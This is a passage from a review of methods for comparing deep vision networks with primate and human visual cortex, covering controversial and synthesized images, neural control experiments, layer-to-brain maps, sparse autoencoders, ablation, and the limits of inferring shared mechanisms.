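Convergence of this kind is compatible with Muzellec and Kar's results because a network can share some dimensions with the brain and have many others that the brain lacks. Suppose half of the variance in a brain region lies along ten dimensions that every trained network has. In one network, these dimensions account for 15% of the variance in a typical unit. The network can then explain 50% of the region's variance, but the region can explain only 15% of the network's. A second network with the same ten dimensions would have the same two scores even if all its other dimensions were different. Researchers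 would therefore be correct to report convergence when looking for shared dimensions and a mismatch when predicting network units from the brain.

The choice of score makes the two findings seem to disagree more than they do. High-variance dimensions dominate RSA, so a few strong shared dimensions can be enough for a high score. The reverse score is an average over units that gives weakly and strongly responding units equal weight. A network's unshared dimensions can therefore lower the reverse score a great deal while hardly affecting RSA.

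The same account would explain why so many networks score about the same. If the forward score comes mostly from dimensions that all good networks share, it reveals little about the dimensions in which they differ. This also limits what convergence implies about the brain. Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may share general-purpose features because natural scenes have strong regularities, and that each system could use those features to build a different solution to a task.

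According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer workable solutions, so more capable networks should eventually arrive at solutions closer to the brain's. This fits the early results, in which networks that recognised objects better also predicted neurons' responses better. More recently, gains in performance have stopped bringing gains in alignment with the brain. Höfling and colleagues take this as a sign that the newest networks are succeeding in ways that are not necessarily brain-like.

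## Images designed to tell models apart

Many networks score about the same in surveys partly because different features tend to occur together in everyday photographs. For example, a photograph that shows the outline of a face usually shows hair too, so a network that detects face outlines and one that detects hair texture will predict similar brain responses.

Suppose a neuron responds only to face outlines, and we record its responses to 1,000 photographs. Half of the photographs contain an outline and half contain hair, but 975 contain either both features or neither. The output of a model that detects only hair will correlate with the neuron's noise-free response at 0.95 and explain 90% of its variance. If noise makes up half of the variance in the recording, a model that detects outlines will explain 50% of the measured variance and the hair model 45%. This difference comes only from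 the 25 photographs that contain just one of the features. If half of the photographs contained just one, the hair model would explain none of the variance.

Researchers can get more informative images by looking for ones on which particular models disagree, using a model to synthesize images that should drive a neuron's activity to a chosen level, or testing the model on images very different from the ones they fitted it on.

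### Images on which models disagree

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed testing models of human vision on images that two models classify differently. A person's answer can't agree with both models, so it must count against at least one. The idea extends earlier work on adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. A controversial image is always an adversarial example for at least one of the two models, but an adversarial example can fool both in the same way, so it isn't necessarily controversial. Researchers can also make a controversial image without knowing the correct answer.

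In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an August 2026 interview from the Zuckerman Institute, Kriegeskorte describes how this worked with handwritten digits. Some models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only which features distinguish one digit from another. Others were generative, meaning they had learned what images of each digit look like and recognized a digit by finding the one that best accounted for the image. People and models both classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so ordinary digits can't show which model is closer to human vision. Kriegeskorte's collaborator Tal Golan therefore synthesized images for every pair of models and every pair of digits. For example, two models might classify the same image with near certainty, one as a 7 and the other as a 3. Volunteers then judged which digits they could see.

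The purely discriminative models could not explain the volunteers' judgments, and a generative model predicted them best. Kriegeskorte concludes that human vision combines a fast discriminative guess with generative computation. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the models also differed in other ways and the judgments don't show how the volunteers made them. Both models in a pair can also be wrong, for example if people see no digit. Kriegeskorte says the researchers usually find that all their current models are wrong, though some are clearly less wrong than others.

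Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) removed one of these other differences by comparing six models of human face perception that had the same network architecture but were trained on different tasks. Such networks often make indistinguishable predictions about randomly chosen faces, so the researchers also synthesized pairs of faces for which the predictions differed. They asked 864 people to judge how dissimilar the faces in each pair were. This task is closer to RSA than naming digits, because the networks have to predict distances.

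The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte that connects controversial images to Bayesian optimal experimental design, which means choosing the experiment expected to reduce our uncertainty most. Suppose we think two models are equally likely to be correct. For an ordinary image of a 7, one model predicts that a person will answer "7" with probability 0.99, and the other with probability 0.98. If the person answers "7", the first model's probability of being correct rises from 50% to only 50.3%. For a controversial image, the models might give that answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and it would then raise the first model's probability of being correct from 50% to 90%. Two more independent answers like this would raise it to 99.9%.

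The images are specific to the models being compared, which is a drawback. The 224 models in Conwell and colleagues' survey form 24,976 pairs, too many for volunteers to view separate images for each pair in a scanner. A new model may also need new images.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

A model metamer is an image that produces the same activations in a network layer as a natural image but looks different to people. To make one, researchers can start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the layer's activations match those for a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog. If the match is exact, any mapping from that layer, linear or not, must predict the same brain response to both images. A brain region that responds differently to the two images is therefore sensitive to a difference that the layer's activations don't capture.

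Metamers provided some of the earlier evidence of differences that had not shown up in ordinary scores. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), a review, cites a 2019 paper that used them to show that networks diverge from human perception. In 2023, Feather, McDermott and colleagues reported that artificial and biological networks also differ in their invariances, the changes to an image that leave their responses the same. Metamers from a network's late layers often look like noise to people.

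### Images that control neurons

Synthesized images can also test a linear mapping from a network to a neuron. If the mapping has found the features that drive the neuron, changing those features in an image should change the neuron's firing as predicted. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, October 2026) describes such a test in monkeys. Leading networks had seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but differences emerged when the researchers used them to control it.

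Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes the experiment in more detail. The researchers recorded neurons in V3, V4 and the front part of IT cortex while five macaques viewed about 1,000 natural images. Overnight, they used ridge regression to fit mappings from ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, and chose the layer that best predicted each recording channel. For the most reliable channels, they then used each network to alter ten starting images, making 11 versions of each. The predicted responses to these versions extended below and above the neuron's range of responses to natural images. In a second session, they showed the monkeys these versions and compared the measured responses with the predictions.

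Feature accentuation alters an image by calculating how each pixel affects the predicted response and changing the pixels accordingly. It therefore depends on all the steps between the image and the chosen layer, whereas an ordinary test depends only on that layer's activations.

All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to new natural images about equally well, but the images altered using each network looked very different. Images altered using the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer controlled the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 between predicted and measured responses for some channels. Adversarial training includes images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead the network, so that such changes no longer affect its answer.

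Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compare two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained. They recorded responses to 800 photographs in parts of IT cortex that respond to faces, and fitted both networks to those responses. At many sites, the two networks explained almost the same share of the variance in responses to new photographs. The researchers then tested how well each network could be used to control responses at the five most reliable sites in each of two monkeys. The table gives the average correlation between the intended and measured responses.

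| | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Second monkey | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The adversarially trained network seemed to rely on the contours of faces, while the standard one seemed to rely more on local textures such as hair and fur. These features often occur together in photographs, which would explain why the two networks had tied.

The researchers also made controversial images for the same two networks. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that the neurons fired less when the standard network predicted a strong response and the adversarially trained network predicted a weak one, and fired more when the predictions were reversed. The features that only the standard network used were therefore misleading, although the two networks shared enough useful features to predict responses to ordinary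 photographs.

These differences are large, but they come from ten sites, which the researchers chose for their reliability. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the changes, so a network could score well even if the neuron's firing rose much less than predicted.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports a harder experiment, in which researchers tried to change the responses of some sites in monkey IT cortex without affecting others. They used a model to design changes to natural images and recorded from seven sites at once. The sites they did not target typically responded almost as they had to the original images. A mapping that had only learned to make images more striking would probably raise the responses of many sites together, and so fail this test.

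### Why good predictors can be poor controllers

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) use a simplified linear model to explain how prediction differs from control. A mapping predicts a neuron's response to an image as $w^\top x$, where $x$ holds the image's features and $w$ the fitted weights. Controlling the neuron means changing the image in the direction of $w$. If a feature hardly varies in natural images, its weight can be badly wrong without noticeably affecting predictions for those images.

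For example, suppose a neuron responds only to broad shape, with a weight of 1. The shape feature has a standard deviation of 1 across the photographs, and a second feature, fine detail, has a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise in the recordings has a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in a fitted weight is approximately

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the noise}}{\sqrt{\text{number of images}}\times\text{standard deviation of the feature}}$$

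With 800 photographs and no penalty on the weights, the typical error in a fitted weight is about 0.04 for shape and 1.8 for fine detail. A regression could easily give fine detail a weight of 2 when its true weight is 0. Its predictions for ordinary photographs would still correlate with the neuron's true response at over 0.999. But if we move an image's features in the direction of the fitted weights, fine detail changes twice as much as shape. The neuron responds only to shape, so its response rises by a fifth of the predicted amount.

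A ridge penalty would shrink the incorrect weight, but it may leave errors that matter only for control, because researchers choose the penalty that gives the best predictions of brain responses to ordinary photographs.

The theory also fits two other findings from the control experiments. Networks that failed at control tended to add fine patterns that had little effect on the neurons. Yet some of these networks could predict which images made with other networks would be effective. In the example, if another network changes only the shape, the faulty mapping predicts the neuron's response correctly. A network with the right features can therefore fail to control a neuron if the mapping also gives weight to the wrong ones.

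Similar errors seem to affect models of the human brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) tested models of regions that respond to faces, places and bodies. When a model used a version of CLIP, an imperceptible change to an image could drastically alter the predicted response. Testing on more photographs would not normally reveal such an error, because photographs rarely differ only in such a specific pattern of tiny changes.

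### Synthesized images in the scanner

In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) tried to control human fMRI responses. They used ridge regression to predict responses to two hours of film clips from 21 layers of one network, Inception V3. They then started with a nearly uniform image and changed it over 2,500 steps to raise the predicted response of a chosen voxel or region. They also subtracted the average weights across voxels or regions so that the image would bring out what was distinctive about the target.

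They judged the images for single voxels only by eye. Those for voxels in V2 contained high-contrast patches in the expected part of the visual field, and those for voxels in face-responsive regions contained eyes and mouths. For the test in the scanner, they made images for five whole regions. In both of the people whose results they report, four of the five regions responded more strongly to the images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person but in only one region for the other person. Images based on the average predictions for four people also worked in a separate group of four, with significant differences in three regions.

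The mapping had evidently learned something about what drives these regions, but the result is a weak test of the network's features. The images for the face-responsive region contained recognizable faces, which would activate it no matter which network produced them. The study also used only one network, so it can't show whether control of brain responses would distinguish between networks in fMRI as it did in the monkey recordings.

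The Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* includes a test of BrainDiVE, which uses an fMRI encoding model to guide a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In 12 new volunteers, the targeted regions responded more selectively to the generated images than to natural ones. The researchers could also activate two face-responsive regions to different degrees. This second result is more informative, because adding a face to an image would not be enough to produce it. However, a diffusion model tends to keep images realistic, so it could leave out the fine patterns that would reveal a bad mapping. Prince and colleagues avoided image generators so that their altered images would depend only on the model they were testing.

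### Images unlike the fitting set

Researchers can also test all their models on one fixed set of unusual images. Gifford and colleagues did this with NSD-synthetic, for which the eight NSD volunteers viewed 284 controlled images in one additional scanning session. These included scenes turned upside down or reduced to line drawings, scenes with as little as 4% of their original contrast, and single words in five positions. More than 60% were spiral gratings or coloured noise.

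Mappings fitted to NSD photographs were less accurate on these images than on new photographs, and their accuracy varied more between networks. The gaps in the table are the largest at any point in visual cortex, measured in percentage points of the variance a model could have explained.

| Networks | NSD photographs | Artificial images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and a vision transformer | AlexNet better in lower areas, transformer in higher ones; gap up to 10 points | Transformer better in both; gap up to 25 points |
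| ResNet-50 trained with labels and the same architecture trained without them (MoCo) | MoCo better in lower areas, labelled version in higher ones; gap up to 5 points | MoCo better in both; gap up to 10 points |

The evidence is probably stronger for the transformer overtaking AlexNet in lower areas than for MoCo overtaking the network trained with labels in higher areas. The artificial images mostly have simple features, which drive higher areas only weakly. Gifford and colleagues recommend the dataset mainly for testing models of lower areas. They also suggest that networks trained without labels are more robust models of visual cortex in general, but their comparison includes only one such network.

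The artificial images came from a separate session, with different tasks and each image shown for two seconds instead of three, so session effects could have lowered the scores. When Gifford and colleagues mapped the similarities between single-trial responses, those from two ordinary NSD sessions overlapped, while those from the artificial-image session formed a separate cluster. This suggests that the images affected the responses more than the change of session did. Also, a session effect could change the networks' ranking only if it affected some networks' scores more than others.

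Gifford and colleagues describe a similar result from St-Yves and colleagues, who compared models that process images in a series of stages with models that do not. The models without this hierarchy predicted responses to the artificial images better, but the difference was much smaller for ordinary photographs. St-Yves and colleagues concluded that the areas from V1 to V4 may have several independent functions instead of forming one processing chain.

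Gifford and colleagues did not design their images around particular networks, so anyone can use the existing recordings to test a new network. But for the same reason, two networks may happen to agree on all 284 images.

### Changing the image without changing the network

All these methods test a mapping on different kinds of images from those researchers used to fit it, so it can no longer rely on features that merely occur together in photographs. When researchers alter an image and a neuron responds as predicted, they also have causal evidence that the alteration affects the neuron. But these methods don't alter anything inside the network, so they can't distinguish two networks whose mappings make the same predictions for every possible image, even if the networks compute those predictions differently.

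The two networks that reported whether exactly one of two dogs faced right are an example. One used "both face right" and "at least one faces right" units, and the other used "left-hand only" and "right-hand only" units. Suppose a voxel responds only when exactly one dog faces right. A linear mapping from either pair of units predicts its response perfectly, so the two mappings would make the same prediction for every image of this kind, and both could be used to control the voxel equally well. To tell the networks apart by their answers, researchers would have to change something inside them, for example by switching off a unit. Without its "both face right" unit, the first network would answer incorrectly when both dogs face right. With either one of its units switched off, the second network would still answer correctly in that case but would fail to recognize one of the two arrangements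 in which a single dog faces right.

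## Using brain responses to label a network's layers and features

Neuroscientists know roughly what many parts of the human visual system respond to, but nobody yet knows this for the layers and features of a new network. Some researchers have therefore reversed the usual comparison, using what they know about the brain region that a layer or feature most resembles to describe the network. For example, if a feature's activations rise and fall with the responses of a face-responsive region, they might call it a face feature.

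### Mapping a network's layers onto the brain

In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, Yang, Gee and Shi (2024) developed FactorTopy, a method for drawing such a map. They applied it mainly to vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called channels, for every patch and another list for the whole image.

A mapping with a separate weight for every channel, patch and layer would have far more weights than NSD has images. FactorTopy instead learns four simpler things for each voxel:

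1. Position: the point in the image at which to read the patch activations.
2. Scale: how much to rely on that point and how much on the list for the whole image.
3. Layer: one weight per layer, with the weights adding up to 1.
4. Channels: the weights of a linear mapping, as in an ordinary encoding model.

A given channel means something different in each layer, so the method also learns to convert every layer's channels into a shared set. The predicted response of voxel $i$ is then

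$$y_i = w_i \cdot \sum_l \omega_{il}\big[(1-\alpha_i)\,p_{il} + \alpha_i\,g_l\big] + b_i$$

Here $p_{il}$ holds the converted channels of layer $l$ at the voxel's position, and $g_l$ holds those for the whole image. The scale is $\alpha_i$, the layer weights are $\omega_{il}$, the channel weights are $w_i$, and $b_i$ is a constant.

Neighbouring voxels usually respond to similar things, so Yang and colleagues also required neighbours to have similar positions, scales and layers. This made the layer weights more concentrated, but it also means the map is smooth partly because of the method.

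The researchers fitted the model to three NSD volunteers and coloured each voxel by the layer with the largest weight. To summarize a map, they calculated the average depth of each voxel's layers, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. They fitted a straight line to these depths across four stages of the visual system, starting with V1, then V2 and V3 together, then a scene-responsive region, and finally a body-responsive region. A slope of 1 would mean that V1 matched the first layer and the body-responsive region matched the last.

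| Network | Variance explained | Depth matched to V1 | Depth matched to body region | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 0.132 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet labels, base size | 0.121 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet labels, large | 0.117 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| MAE, huge | 0.132 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| SAM, huge | 0.120 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

MAE learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, and SAM learns to outline objects. CLIP and MAE predicted brain responses equally well, but CLIP's layers followed the order of the brain regions much more closely. The map between layers and brain regions therefore shows a difference between the two networks that the overall prediction score does not.

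In the networks trained on ImageNet labels or on outlining objects, the last layer matched intermediate brain regions instead of the highest ones. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because simple labels are more primitive than language. Another explanation is that the last layer specializes in the training task and discards information that high-level regions keep, so an earlier layer predicts those regions better. The map can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows only which layer predicts a region best.

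Training with language is also not enough to explain CLIP's slope. A CLIP network trained on only 1.4 million images had a slope of 0.11, compared with 0.39 for the base-size network trained on a similar number of ImageNet photographs.

Yang and colleagues also argue that networks with a brain-like order forget less when they learn a new task. They retrained four networks on small sets of skin-lesion and satellite images and measured how much each network's brain score fell. CLIP had a slope of 0.50 and lost 12% to 15% of its score. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, had the next-highest slope (0.41) but lost the most, 34% to 36%. MAE lost about as much as CLIP, although its slope was only 0.32. This is weak evidence for the claim because it comes from only four networks, and a lower brain score is only an indirect sign that a network has forgotten its original task.

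### Tests of the maps

A brain-like order of layers does not guarantee good performance. In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) measured how closely the layers of 29 networks followed the order of the visual areas. Networks that recognized objects more accurately tended to follow that order less closely.

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, used a stricter test of whether a layer corresponds to a brain region. They replaced the layer's activations with brain activity and checked whether the network could then recognize the object. In three datasets, activity from every region along the ventral stream worked best when substituted into later layers, which conflicts with the usual match between early regions and early layers. This may be because later regions send information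 about object categories back to early ones. The networks were convolutional, so the result doesn't directly contradict the map of CLIP, but it shows that the layer that best predicts a region's activity may not be the layer that this activity can best replace.

*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) remade Yang and colleagues' maps by matching each voxel to the layer containing the single feature most similar to it. Averaged over volunteers, the similarity between the original and new maps was about 0.7 for CLIP and the ImageNet network but only 0.22 for MAE and SAM. MAE's last layer, for example, matched no region in the original maps but matched high-level visual cortex in the new ones. The new maps agreed better than the originals with those from a third method, which picks the layer that explains the most variance in each voxel.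 The maps of MAE and SAM therefore depend heavily on the method, and we should be cautious about using them to infer how those networks work.

Mao and colleagues also report hierarchy slopes of 0.87 to 0.94 and conclude that all the networks are organized like the brain. But their slope is the cosine between the layer numbers assigned to the voxels and a list with 0 for voxels in early regions and 1 for voxels in high-level regions. If three quarters of the voxels were in high-level regions, a map that matched every voxel to the same layer would score 0.87. So these slopes are not comparable with Yang and colleagues' and are little evidence of a brain-like order.

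### Sparse autoencoders and mixed features

Single features are harder to label than layers because a unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have units. They can do this by spreading each feature over several units, as long as few features appear in the same image.

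When a unit responds to several features, it may correlate only weakly with a voxel that responds to just one of them. Suppose a voxel responds only to faces, and every unit that responds to faces also responds equally to wheels and printed text. If the three features are uncorrelated and vary equally, such a unit will correlate with the voxel at only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, even without noise. With $n$ features, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$. A linear mapping can undo some of the mixing by combining units, but it can't separate all the features if there are more features than units.

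A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts a layer's activations $x$ into a much longer list of features $z$, then uses $z$ to reconstruct the activations:

$$z = \max(0,\, Wx+b), \qquad \hat{x} = W^\top z$$

Training minimizes $\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_k |z_k|$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second pushes most features to zero, so each image activates only a few. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

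*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* tested whether separating mixed features reveals similarities that ordinary scores miss. The researchers first trained pairs of tiny networks to represent up to 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair had different starting weights and mixed the features differently. Replacing the units with features from sparse autoencoders greatly improved the one-to-one match between networks with 16 or 32 units. It worsened the match between networks with 8 units, possibly because the two networks had few features in common. The researchers used autoencoders with random weights to control for the fact that the autoencoders produced more values than there were units, many of them zero.

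The researchers then predicted NSD responses in the higher ventral stream. For one volunteer, using autoencoder features instead of units improved the linear mapping's score by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer, and results for three other volunteers were similar. The autoencoders were not trained on brain data, so the improvement didn't come from fitting them to the brain. But an autoencoder includes a non-linear step, and the researchers acknowledge that the autoencoder may build new features instead of recovering the network's own. Some of the extra similarity would then come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

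### The best match among many features

Mao and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to label features directly, in a method called SAE-BrainMap. They trained one autoencoder for each layer of six networks, with 16 times as many features as the layer has channels, which gives 147,456 features for a transformer with 12 layers of 768 channels. They then calculated the correlation (as a cosine between standardized responses) between every feature and every voxel in nine visual regions, using up to 9,000 photographs per person, and assigned each voxel the feature with the highest correlation.

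The paper reports a maximum similarity of 0.76, which is the best match for a single voxel in one volunteer across all the networks and their features. The highest figure it gives for any individual network is 0.644, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 0.76 over the same six networks. Typical matches are much weaker. The average voxel's best feature has a similarity of about 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance, although noise in the scans accounts for some of the shortfall.

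The best match among so many pairs needs to be compared with the best match expected by chance. Mao and colleagues don't report this null comparison. The simplest way to make one would be to shuffle the photographs so that features and voxels no longer corresponded. Over 9,000 photographs, a chance correlation is typically about $1/\sqrt{9000}$, or 0.01, and the largest of ten billion would be only about 0.07 if the responses followed a bell curve. Chance alone therefore can't explain either 0.76 or 0.24.

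A more useful comparison would keep the photographs in order and replace the learned features with random ones, or with features from an untrained network. Many properties of a photograph vary together, so even a fairly arbitrary feature may correlate with a voxel. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) made a similar comparison for the language model GPT-2 XL. In one layer, features related to meaning predicted brain responses with a correlation of 0.271, but an equal number of random features reached 0.187. Without a similar figure for SAE-BrainMap, we don't know how much of its similarity depends on what the networks learned.

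The labels look plausible. In CLIP's last layer, the features that best matched brain regions responsive to faces, bodies, scenes, words and food responded most strongly to photographs of those things. However, Mao and colleagues showed only the top five photographs for each feature, so we can learn little from them about what else activates it.

They also say that CLIP forms low-level information about an image first, turns it into high-level information, and later reconstructs the low-level information. But they measured a resemblance between some late features and voxels in early visual areas. The network could have carried the low-level information forward from its early layers rather than reconstructing it, and they didn't change anything inside the network to test this.

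### Visual prototypes

*Prototypes of the Mind* (Chen, Ahn and Tsao, 2026) uses a similar method, mainly to interpret the brain. Its model describes each part of a photograph as a combination of up to 128 of 1,000 learned prototypes, which represent recurring patterns such as faces, buildings or zebras. The prototypes are built from the activations of an existing network, such as DINOv3. A linear mapping then predicts each voxel's response from the prototypes, so the mapping's weights show which patterns the voxel seems to respond to most strongly.

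With DINOv3, prototypes raised the average correlation with brain responses from 0.338 to 0.394. Face regions had large weights for face prototypes, as expected, but one region that responds to written words had large weights for food. Chen and colleagues suggest that pictures of food share textures or repeated circular shapes with strings of letters. If so, it would be wrong to call this a food region because of its prototypes, and researchers could make the same mistake when they label a network feature by its brain region.

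Chen and colleagues also trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from their prototypes. When they removed the face prototypes, faces disappeared from the image and most of the rest stayed the same. Adding face prototypes raised the predicted response of face regions by 0.81 in relative terms, compared with 0.24 for random prototypes. These predictions come from the same model the researchers used to choose the prototypes, so they don't yet show how a real brain would respond. The experiment also changed the images, not the network that processed them.

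### A feature that matches a face region

A network feature can match a face-responsive brain region well without detecting faces. Suppose a feature in a late layer of CLIP correlates at 0.61 with such a region. If noise makes up half of the variance in the region's recorded response, even a perfect face feature would correlate at only 0.71. But if 400 of 1,000 photographs contain a face, and skin colours are visible in 380 of these and in 50 of the other 600, a feature that responded only to skin colour would also correlate with the region at 0.61.

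Several explanations are therefore possible, and each predicts different responses to new images.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Edit the face out of a photograph; show drawn, grey and off-centre faces | The response disappears when the face does, and remains for the unusual faces |
| Skin colour | Show green or grey faces, hands, and skin-coloured objects | Hands and skin-coloured objects cause a strong response, but green and grey faces don't |
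| Round shapes | Show clocks, plates and balls, and faces with the outline covered | Clocks, plates and balls cause a strong response, and covered faces a weak one |
| Central position | Move faces to the edge and put other objects in the centre | Any object in the centre causes a strong response |
| Shared session timing | Scan the same images again in new sessions and a different order | The feature no longer correlates with the region |

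Central position is a realistic concern because photographers often put people in the middle of the picture and NSD's volunteers looked at the centre of the screen. In Yang and colleagues' maps, the voxels matched to CLIP's later layers used only the centre of the image. Session timing is less likely to matter in NSD because a network's activations don't depend on when a volunteer saw an image.

The image tests should include both the feature and the brain region, because the two can correlate while responding to different things. The network can process thousands of new images in minutes, but testing the brain region requires more scans or a model that predicts the region's responses.

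In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test for brain regions. For each of 260 concepts, their system, BrainTRACE, generates images that contain the concept, edited versions without it, and images of things that often appear alongside it. For a human face, an edit might remove the face or replace it with an animal's. An encoding model then predicts each voxel's response to each image.

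In one NSD volunteer, about 70% of the regions that an earlier method had linked to a concept failed the test. For example, a region that seemed to represent surfing probably responded to water, people or body poses. The test is strict because it compares the concept with the alternatives that activate each voxel most, and a few badly generated images could make a real match fail. But known regions for faces, bodies and words did well, so the test's strictness is probably not the only reason for the high failure rate. Golbari and colleagues did not apply the test to network features, although the same images would work for those features.

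The label "face" can be correct for both a network's units and a brain region even when they respond differently to some kinds of faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, used a standard brain-scanning test to find units in 35 networks that preferred faces, scenes, bodies or words. All the trained networks had such units. But the brain's main face region responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, and the networks' face units did not show this pattern.

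### Removing the feature

If our CLIP feature passed all the image tests, we would know that it responds to faces. Calling it a face detector usually implies that the network also uses it to recognize faces, but later layers might ignore it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the later layers of one vision transformer, the most active features were often not the ones that drove the classification. Removing the most active features for a class harmed the network's performance on other classes more than on that class.

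Ablation tests whether a network uses a feature. Researchers set the feature's activation to zero, or to its average, and measure how the network's output changes.

| Faces recognized after removal | Other objects recognized | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | The network needs the feature mainly for faces |
| 40% | 41% | The removal damaged the network in general |
| 89% | 90% | The network ignores the feature or can do without it |

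Researchers should also remove random features of similar strength, to see how much damage any removal would cause.

Yang and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and the 2025 study of mixed features did not remove units to test whether a network could still recognize faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty did remove units, but they measured how well the networks predicted brain responses.

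In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) found units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words in a network trained without labels. Removing the units for one category selectively impaired recognition of that category. The same units also predicted responses in the corresponding regions of the human brain.

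In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with Topo-Omni, a network for images, sound and text. Its training encourages units to respond like their neighbours on a simulated sheet of cortex. Suppressing the 10% of units that preferred faces most strongly reduced face identification to almost zero, while recognition of bodies, scenes and objects changed little. When the researchers instead activated 15% of the face units, the network's output indicated a face for almost every input.

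This is good evidence that the units in both studies help the networks recognize faces. But the researchers chose those units by their responses to faces, not by their similarity to a brain region. The results therefore don't show that matching units to the brain is a good way to find the features a network uses.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, though with language models. They had 17 models complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. People had solved the same kind of problem while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers used RSA to compare these recordings with each model's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words. They also measured how much each head contributed to the correct answer.

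The two rankings of the heads were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017. Removing the heads that contributed most reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did. For the most brain-like heads, this difference was up to 12.8 points. One group of heads focused on the item that differed from the rest, as people's eyes did, but removing these heads usually reduced accuracy less than removing random ones.

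Similarity to the brain was therefore a poor guide to which heads mattered, although removing brain-like heads did more harm than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models. The relation may be weak partly because the RDMs covered only eight patterns, which gives 28 distances, so the ranking by brain similarity was probably imprecise. Vision networks and fMRI could also give a different result. Pinier and colleagues' experiment would be straightforward to repeat with the features that best match a face region.

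A small effect of ablation can also be misleading, because other features may compensate for the missing one. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), GPT-2 had to predict a person's name, and some of its features responded to particular names. Removing one of these features weakened the model's preference for the name it responded to, but removing fifteen at once still left 98% of the model's answers correct. Increasing a feature's activation can help in such cases, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did with the face units, because features that compensate for a missing one won't necessarily counteract one that is too strong.

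## From similar responses to claims about mechanism

Researchers who find that a network responds like a brain region often suggest that the two work in the same way. The inference has three steps:

1. If a network and a brain region share a mechanism, they will respond alike to the same images.
2. This network and this brain region respond alike.
3. Therefore, they share a mechanism.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if we accept both premises, and both need qualifying. Noise and session effects can make two systems with the same mechanism look different, and "respond alike" usually means a high score on one set of photographs.

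### One function, many mechanisms

Guest and Martin (2023) make this objection in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. Inferring a shared mechanism from similar responses commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed the street. Similar responses can also have more than one cause, because very different mechanisms can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

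Guest and Martin compare two clocks that look identical, one run by clockwork and the other by a digital chip. Both show the right time, but we can't learn how the chip works by studying the cogs. The same problem arises if we try to explain a network by studying a brain region that gives similar outputs.

We could make the argument valid by reversing the first premise to "if a model's responses correlate with human data, the model does what humans do". Guest and Martin find this assumption behind many claims in the field, but point out that researchers apply it inconsistently. Tiny changes to a photograph of a panda can make a network label it a gibbon, which a person would not do. If the reversed premise were true, such a network could not correlate with human data, yet many such networks do. Researchers usually respond that the network needs better training or a better design. They therefore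 treat a success as evidence of a shared mechanism but don't treat a failure as evidence against the premise.

Some researchers who predict brain activity from networks accept the objection. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (2024), which is about language, agrees that good predictions don't show that a model and the brain are equivalent, but says that poor predictions clearly show they aren't. The second claim is too strong for fMRI, where a timing bias can lower the correct network's score.

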